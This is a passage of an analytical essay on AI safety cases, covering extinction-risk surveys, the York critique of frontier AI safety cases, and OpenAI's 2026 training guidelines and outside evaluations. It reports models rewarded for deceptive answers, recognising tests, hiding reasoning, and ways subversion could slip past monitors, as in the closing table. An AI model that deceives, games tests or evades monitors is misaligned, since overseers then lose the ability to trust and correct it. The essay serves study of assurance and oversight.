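They aren't independent, so the true figure would be lower. Still, a forecast that strong should look either right or exaggerated within a few years.

The surveys can't establish that the probability of extinction is 5% or that it is 1 in 100,000. People who answer in round percentages are not distinguishing between very small probabilities. The engineer says he needs only the right category, but the categories on his matrix differ by factors of ten, and the surveys are too unreliable to show which of the low-probability categories is right.

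His verdict could stand without the survey, however, because it follows from the rule that a company must show a potentially catastrophic operation is safe before beginning it. Under this rule, a developer who says the chance of extinction is tiny has to demonstrate it, as the Manhattan Project's scientists did for the chance of igniting the atmosphere. The rule applies only to credible scenarios, so the dispute is about whether extinction is more like the exploding reactor or the meteor. The surveys are more useful here. If half of the researchers who answered put the chance at 5% or more, it is difficult to class extinction with the meteor, even though their numbers are poor estimates. Khlaaf could answer that agreement among researchers is no substitute for a testable mechanism.

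### Two meanings of "suffice"

Khlaaf and the ExxonMobil engineer disagree about extinction, but both apply the standards of older industries and conclude that some AI should not be built or used. Khlaaf and Myers West write that established principles "would deem many AI systems unsafe and insecure for military use". The AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* draws on a report by Guerra and Khlaaf to argue that even tiny errors can compromise a plant's safety thresholds, so the US government must keep generative AI out of nuclear licensing. The engineer says that a mature industry facing a risk as large as the one he plots would halt immediately. He wants an international agreement not to build superintelligence until people know how to do so safely.

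The two refusals differ in scope. Khlaaf would keep a model out of particular uses, but a company could still sell it for others. The engineer would stop developers from building a certain kind of system, because he doubts that anyone could contain a hostile superintelligence. A hospital's decision to reject a chatbot would not address his worry. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers also favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

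If the methods lead to these refusals, people who say that existing methods suffice may mean either that the methods let an engineer reach a defensible decision about whether to use a system, or that they let a company reduce the system's risk to a tolerable level and still have the product it wanted.

Judging a system takes much less information than making it safe. An engineer who can't estimate a model's failure rate can still decide that nobody has shown it to be low enough for a reactor. The lack of numbers, which Khlaaf concedes, is then a reason to refuse the model and doesn't count against the method. To make the system safe, the engineer would need those numbers, or a good substitute, to know when the safeguards were sufficient.

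Safety methods are poor guides if they lead engineers to reject every AI system. An engineer who rejects every system that lacks a measured failure rate will also reject some that would have saved lives. Khlaaf and Myers West do not accept average human performance as the acceptable level of risk, because AI fails unpredictably and in ways that differ from human errors. This is a good reason not to treat equal error rates as proof of equal safety, particularly since one model's mistake can recur wherever people use it. But a hospital deciding whether to use an AI warning system also needs to know how many patients its staff miss without one, so that it can judge the harm of rejecting the system.

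For narrow uses, existing methods can support either approval or refusal. The hospital that checks 3,000 drafts could find no omissions and go ahead, or find twenty and stop. For a general-purpose agent with broad permissions, nobody can yet collect a representative sample of its use or rule out that it recognises the tests, so a regulator applying a strict limit would have to refuse approval. Companies that say existing methods suffice usually hope for permission to continue, but a regulator who agreed and applied a nuclear reactor's standards to such an agent would have to refuse permission.

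## The dispute over safety cases for frontier AI

In Britain, a company that wants to run an offshore oil platform has to write a safety case. The nuclear industry there formally adopted the method in 1965, and carmakers and hospitals have since taken it up. AI researchers followed in 2024, but some safety engineers think they adopted the name and the basic idea and left out much of the method.

### How engineers build one

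A safety case consists of a claim, evidence, and an argument that the evidence supports the claim. Suppose the hospital that drafts discharge letters with a language model writes one. Its top claim is that the software is acceptably safe to use on the general medical wards. One of the claims beneath it is that fewer than 1 draft in 1,000 leaves out a drug that the ward has stopped. The evidence is that doctors checked 3,000 drafts and found no such mistake. The argument is that the hospital picked those drafts at random, that its patients and record-keeping have not changed since, and that finding no mistakes in 3,000 drafts is enough to support the figure. A sceptical reviewer can then question a particular step, for example by asking whether tired doctors would have spotted a missing drug.

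Engineers often draw a safety case's argument as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the ends of the branches. One notation for this is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, about three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in GSN by 2014. Work on a safety case begins with the design, while engineers can still change it, and continues until the product is retired.

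Bloomfield and Rushby want a case to give two separate judgements: how safe the system is, and how far to trust that estimate. The second can matter more than the first. Suppose a case puts the chance of a disaster at 1 in a million, and its writers are 95% confident in their reasoning. If the reasoning is wrong, the chance might be 1 in 100. The overall chance is then

0.95 × 0.000001 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0005

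or about 1 in 2,000, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is mistaken.

### The version for frontier AI

Two 2024 papers applied safety cases to frontier AI: *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, by Joshua Clymer and three co-authors, and *Safety cases for frontier AI*, by Marie Davidsen Buhl and four colleagues. Both cited the method's use in other fields, and Clymer and colleagues noted that six British industries had adopted it.

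The idea spread quickly. AISI made safety cases a research programme the same year, and its researchers have since helped to draft sample arguments. One argues that a model cannot carry out serious cyberattacks, and another that outside controls would contain a model whatever it tried to do. Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote safety cases into their frameworks, and DeepMind has published a safety case on scheming. None of the AI work that Feakins, Habli and Morgan list had gone through formal peer review, which they attribute to the speed of the field.

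### The criticism from York

Feakins, Habli and Morgan, of the University of York, published their critique in March 2026. Their main complaint is that the argument for safety starts too late. Clymer and colleagues wrote that they "specifically focus on deployment decisions", and the critics think most of the later work does much the same. Under this approach, a developer finishes a model, tests it, finds nothing alarming and argues that release is safe. The critics say no other safety-critical industry would accept this. An aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". Manufacturers do test propellers against bird strikes, but those tests are one step in a much longer safety argument.

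Similar decisions for AI would include filtering material about weapons out of the training data. A developer might also decline to build a model that performs better but reasons in a form people cannot read.

The complaint fits Clymer's paper better than Buhl's *Safety cases for frontier AI*, which asks developers to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, and counts design, training and fine-tuning as development. The critics acknowledge that Buhl's paper briefly discusses the whole life cycle.

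AI researchers also have a reason to rely on tests of the finished model. A developer who filters the training data has to test the model to find out what information it lacks as a result, whereas an aircraft engineer can calculate how thickening a spar will change a wing. Development decisions are therefore weaker evidence of safety for a language model than for an aeroplane.

Evidence about how a model was trained is still valuable because it doesn't share the main weakness of tests, which is that a model can recognise a test and behave well in it. Recognising a test doesn't change what the trainers rewarded. When OpenAI suspected that GPT-5.6 Sol had earned higher rewards for deceptive answers, it had a reason to doubt the model's honesty that did not depend on test scores.

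The critics also find gaps inside the arguments. In the sample case about cyberattacks, evidence sits directly beneath the claim that the system poses no risk of a novel attack, although the notation has a place for the reasoning that connects them. Suppose the evidence is that the model failed all of 200 hacking exercises. Somebody still has to argue that the exercises resemble real attacks, that the testers gave the model suitable tools and enough time, and that customers will not get more out of it than the testers did. If the case omits these assumptions, a reviewer may not think to question them.

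The critics also object to dividing up the life cycle. Benjamin Hilton and colleagues at AISI proposed a separate case for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a vast amount of text. The critics reply that the stages affect one another, so an assessor has to look at them together. Yet their own example has separate branches for development, deployment and the period after deployment, though all of them support one top claim. A pretraining case could support such a claim too if it listed its assumptions about the later stages, much as an engine's certificate states the limits within which the engine is safe.

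The critics' argument about organisations is stronger. They read Hilton and colleagues as implying that arguments based on a developer's safety culture matter only for less capable systems, and suggest that such arguments matter more as systems become more capable and harder to understand. The June 2026 alarm at OpenAI supports this view, since staff saw the agents' message board but the leaders responsible for incidents never learned of its significance.

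### Whether the appeal to other industries lapses

Feakins, Habli and Morgan use these differences to question the argument for safety cases in frontier AI. As they reconstruct it, AI researchers reason that developers of frontier AI should use safety cases because safety-critical industries have used them and offer techniques that can be transferred. The three critics argue that if nobody transfers any of the relevant techniques, those industries' experience no longer supports the conclusion, and presenting evidence at deployment should be called something else.

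This is right as a conditional. If a hospital copied pilots' checklists but had its surgeons fill them in after each operation, aviation's good record would be no reason to expect fewer surgical mistakes, because pilots' checklists work by catching errors before take-off.

Critics of frontier AI safety cases acknowledge that every paper they surveyed draws on safety engineering in some form, and that the field generally tries to use its notations. The borrowing is partial, and the critics don't establish how much is enough for the method's benefits to carry over. That depends on what made the older industries safer. A safety case written at the end of development would gain little if the benefit came from dealing with hazards during design, but a good deal if it came from having to set out the reasoning for an outsider to attack.

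Neither side offers much evidence on whether safety cases prevent accidents. Their use in six industries does not show that they do, and the critics themselves cite a 2008 article by the safety engineer Timothy Kelly called *Are safety cases working?* Even without the precedent of other industries, a written argument that others can examine might be worth having for AI.

### An example argument and its limits

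The critics offer their own sample safety case, drawn in GSN. Its top claim is that the frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. The argument beneath it addresses two hazardous events. One concerns the model's ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The other is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves as its trainers want while pursuing some other goal. The critics say the definition of this second hazard is less certain. For each event, the argument covers controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. Every branch ends in evidence from published research, including work on filtering training data, classifiers that block attempts to get round a model's restrictions, and automated auditing.

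They also work through the CBRN hazard step by step. The developer cannot eliminate the hazard because there is too much training data to remove all the dangerous knowledge from it. Training the model on people's ratings of its answers reduces the risk, but imperfectly, so the developer adds deliberative alignment, a further kind of training. A "risk owner" then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. In their example, the risk owner accepts that training on people's ratings may have made the model more inclined to flatter its users.

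That last step is odd, because flattery is a side effect of the remedy. The example includes no estimate of the risk that remains from the hazard itself, which is that the model still helps somebody make a weapon.

The sample has other gaps that a reviewer from an older industry would notice. Its top claim names no application, although under the definition the critics quote, a safety case must be for a given application in a given operating environment. The sample also covers only two hazards, which cannot support a claim about every catastrophe. The critics say they chose these two from many and present the work as a foundation, so it is fairer to read the sample as a template. Part of its evidence on deceptive alignment is the experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which models often suspected they were being tested. A diagram can show a reviewer which claim that evidence supports,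 but it does not make the evidence stronger.

The critics also concede that many existing techniques may not suit frontier AI. They expect many quantitative methods from older industries to work poorly because the systems are non-deterministic and the uncertainty is high. They expect the same of formal methods applied to large neural networks, since engineers have long doubted the practical value of such methods even for modest software. They acknowledge long-standing reservations about safety integrity levels. They call setting safety requirements one of the biggest challenges, because frontier AI lacks the established regulations and standards from which other industries derive them. Their answer to a risk of infinite severity, the ALARP principle, does not work either. They mainly expect the process to carry over, in which engineers find hazards, reduce the risks, record who accepted the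 remaining risk, and revise all this as the system changes. Engineers could use STPA to find the hazards.

### Boundaries, limits and missing theories

Bloomfield and Rushby had already argued, in a paper for a British government conference on AI safety frameworks, that the frameworks drew the boundary of the system too narrowly. The commitments from the Seoul summit concentrated on malicious users of very powerful future models and left out unemployment, careless work by mediocre AI and the running of the service itself. They mentioned the CrowdStrike crash, in which a faulty software update disabled computers around the world. An AI company could distribute a bad update just as widely. Such risks count toward the total risk the public will tolerate. If the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year and the update system accounts for half of it, the model has to meet a limit of 1 in 20,000.

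They also found the limit vague, and wanted careful definitions of "catastrophic" and "existential" and an open assessment of which risks the public cares about. Clymer and colleagues do define a catastrophe, as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, but their definition doesn't specify how unlikely a developer must make it. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that widespread small harms, such as distress from talking to chatbots, must also be weighed against pollution from one AI-controlled chemical plant. Tolerance also varies with the technology, since the public seems to tolerate deaths caused by self-driving cars about a hundred times less than deaths caused by human drivers.

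Their most serious finding is that AI assurance lacks theories of behaviour. They distinguish a measured claim, such as "the tests found no errors", from a useful claim, such as "the program has no unreachable code". For conventional software, engineers can get from one to the other because they have theories of what each kind of testing can reveal. A developer whose model failed 200 hacking exercises has a measured claim, but no established theory connects it to the useful claim that the model cannot carry out a serious attack. That argument may be missing from the cyberattack sample because nobody knows how to write it.

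Bloomfield and Rushby give an example of a strong safety argument. When people fear that a civil nuclear reactor could explode like a bomb, engineers can reply that the core, by design, does not contain enough fissile material. This is far more convincing than a calculation that an explosion is unlikely. An argument that an AI model is unable to do something sounds similar but is much weaker, because it rests on the model's failures in tests rather than on physics.

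They accept that the first seven steps of their eight-step process are hard to apply to general-purpose models. The eighth step, the safety case, is meant to show that the other seven were good enough. They recommend working through representative applications in detail, which would give a safety case some support, but only for those applications.

### Whether a safety case can mislead

AI researchers also have doubts, including some who favour safety cases. Hilton and colleagues, who call the method scalable, listed open problems in 2025. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, these include which notation to use and what the top claim should be. For aircraft makers, the regulator largely answers the question about the top claim. Hilton and colleagues also ask how far current training encourages deceptive behaviour.

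Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argued in 2025 that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", and that developers should instead concentrate on gathering evidence and publish reports on risk. A company that sets out to write a case for safety has chosen its conclusion before it starts, and its staff may stop looking for problems once the document reads well.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan reply that Greenblatt is repeating an old debate within safety engineering. Engineers call a case that rubber-stamps a decision "paper safety", and the three cite the official review of the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006. They argue that a proper case gathers evidence about risk throughout development, and so does what Greenblatt wants.

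That reply describes good practice, but the Nimrod review concerned an industry with decades of experience of safety cases. Bloomfield and Rushby take the danger more seriously, calling complacency and confirmation bias the main hazards of assurance. In their approach, a reviewer can challenge any part of the argument with a "defeater", a claim that some step is wrong, which the writers must either refute or openly accept as a remaining risk. They also want separate counter-cases that argue for the opposite conclusion. Feakins, Habli and Morgan are less keen on a similar-sounding proposal by Clymer and colleagues to review "risk cases" alongside safety cases, because risk cases were designed to replace safety cases and Britain's Ministry of Defence rejected them.

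Dillon Bowen and colleagues fear that safety cases will let testing end too early. They read a 1997 British military standard as allowing evaluators to stop testing once they have confirmed one compelling case. A company might then publish only its argument about the safeguarded model and never reveal what the model could do if somebody removed the safeguards. Bowen and colleagues therefore want companies to report tests of a model before and after adding safeguards. Feakins, Habli and Morgan call this reading of the standard a straw man, because the Ministry of Defence expects safety work to continue until a system is retired. They seem to be right about the ministry. But they allow that Bowen and colleagues may have been reacting to how AI researchers use safety cases, and on that point the two sides largely agree.

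### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

On 28 September 2026, two months after the disclosures about the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that frontier reinforcement learning runs, in which a model earns rewards for its results, should not continue without "structured safety documentation". OpenAI does not demand full safety cases, which it calls an "aspirational north star". It doubts that cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed.

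The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the technical guidelines. Developers should clean their training data and avoid rewarding models for cheating. The automated graders that assign rewards should not see a model's written reasoning, so that training does not teach the model to hide its reasoning. Developers should track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and stop the run if that rate reaches a set level. They should have models attack the isolation around the training environment and keep records that agents cannot alter. They should also run live monitoring that can pause a model automatically, which would have mattered after the June alarm.

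In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz lists organisational measures that include written dissents before a run, approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, the ability to pause or reverse a run, an account of the remaining risk, and public disclosure of investigations. He thinks that carrying out all of them would put OpenAI far ahead of present practice but would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He also worries about relying on lists, which can omit whatever nobody thought of.

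Judged by the York criticism, the guidelines clearly improve the timing, because they apply while developers can still change the model. But they cover only reinforcement learning and leave out deployment, so they still address only part of the life cycle. They are also more a list of precautions than an argument. A safety case would have to explain why the precautions are sufficient, and would need a limit to compare the remaining risk with.

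The security researcher Sean Heelan, whom Mowshowitz quotes, objects that OpenAI assumes the training must happen and promises to keep incidents to a minimum. He would expect a guarantee that the models won't interfere with other people's systems, and would allow training only on that condition. This is close to the refinery engineer's rule that a company must show an operation is safe before starting it.

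OpenAI resumed frontier reinforcement learning on 1 October, three days after publishing the guidelines. Jaspreet Singh of Reuters reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that the company had added safeguards and cut the training off from the internet. Later that month, METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. Any safety case for the training would have relied partly on those systems to contain the models.

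OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before release. This addresses much of the complaint about a divided life cycle. During training, OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet trust the model's alignment. It relies more on the model's own good behaviour later, when the model has wider access.

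OpenAI also signed agreements with four outside assessors that month to complement its safety cases. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reproduces the four claims that one of them, Apollo Research, will test. The table pairs each claim with a way it could fail.

| Claim | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Training did not encourage the model to subvert its developers | A reward that nobody examined favoured hiding mistakes |
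| Strong tests and red teaming do not bring out subversion | The model recognises the tests |
| Models have not attempted subversion during internal use | The monitors missed the attempts |
| Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable | The model acts without writing its reasons down |

This is more of an argument than a list of precautions. The claim about training provides the kind of evidence from development that Feakins, Habli and Morgan wanted. The claim about detection supports the one about internal use, since a clean record means little unless the monitors would have noticed an attempt. If Apollo finds that models can hide their reasoning, the clean record would also be weaker evidence.

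Outsiders will see only part of the evidence. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but says the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

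Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed that all developers show that their safeguards are sufficient before their models pass each of a series of capability thresholds. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that the first threshold would prioritize how well people can monitor a model. Developers would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity can indicate that a model has become more capable, but it doesn't measure the risk that remains with safeguards in place or how much risk the public would accept.
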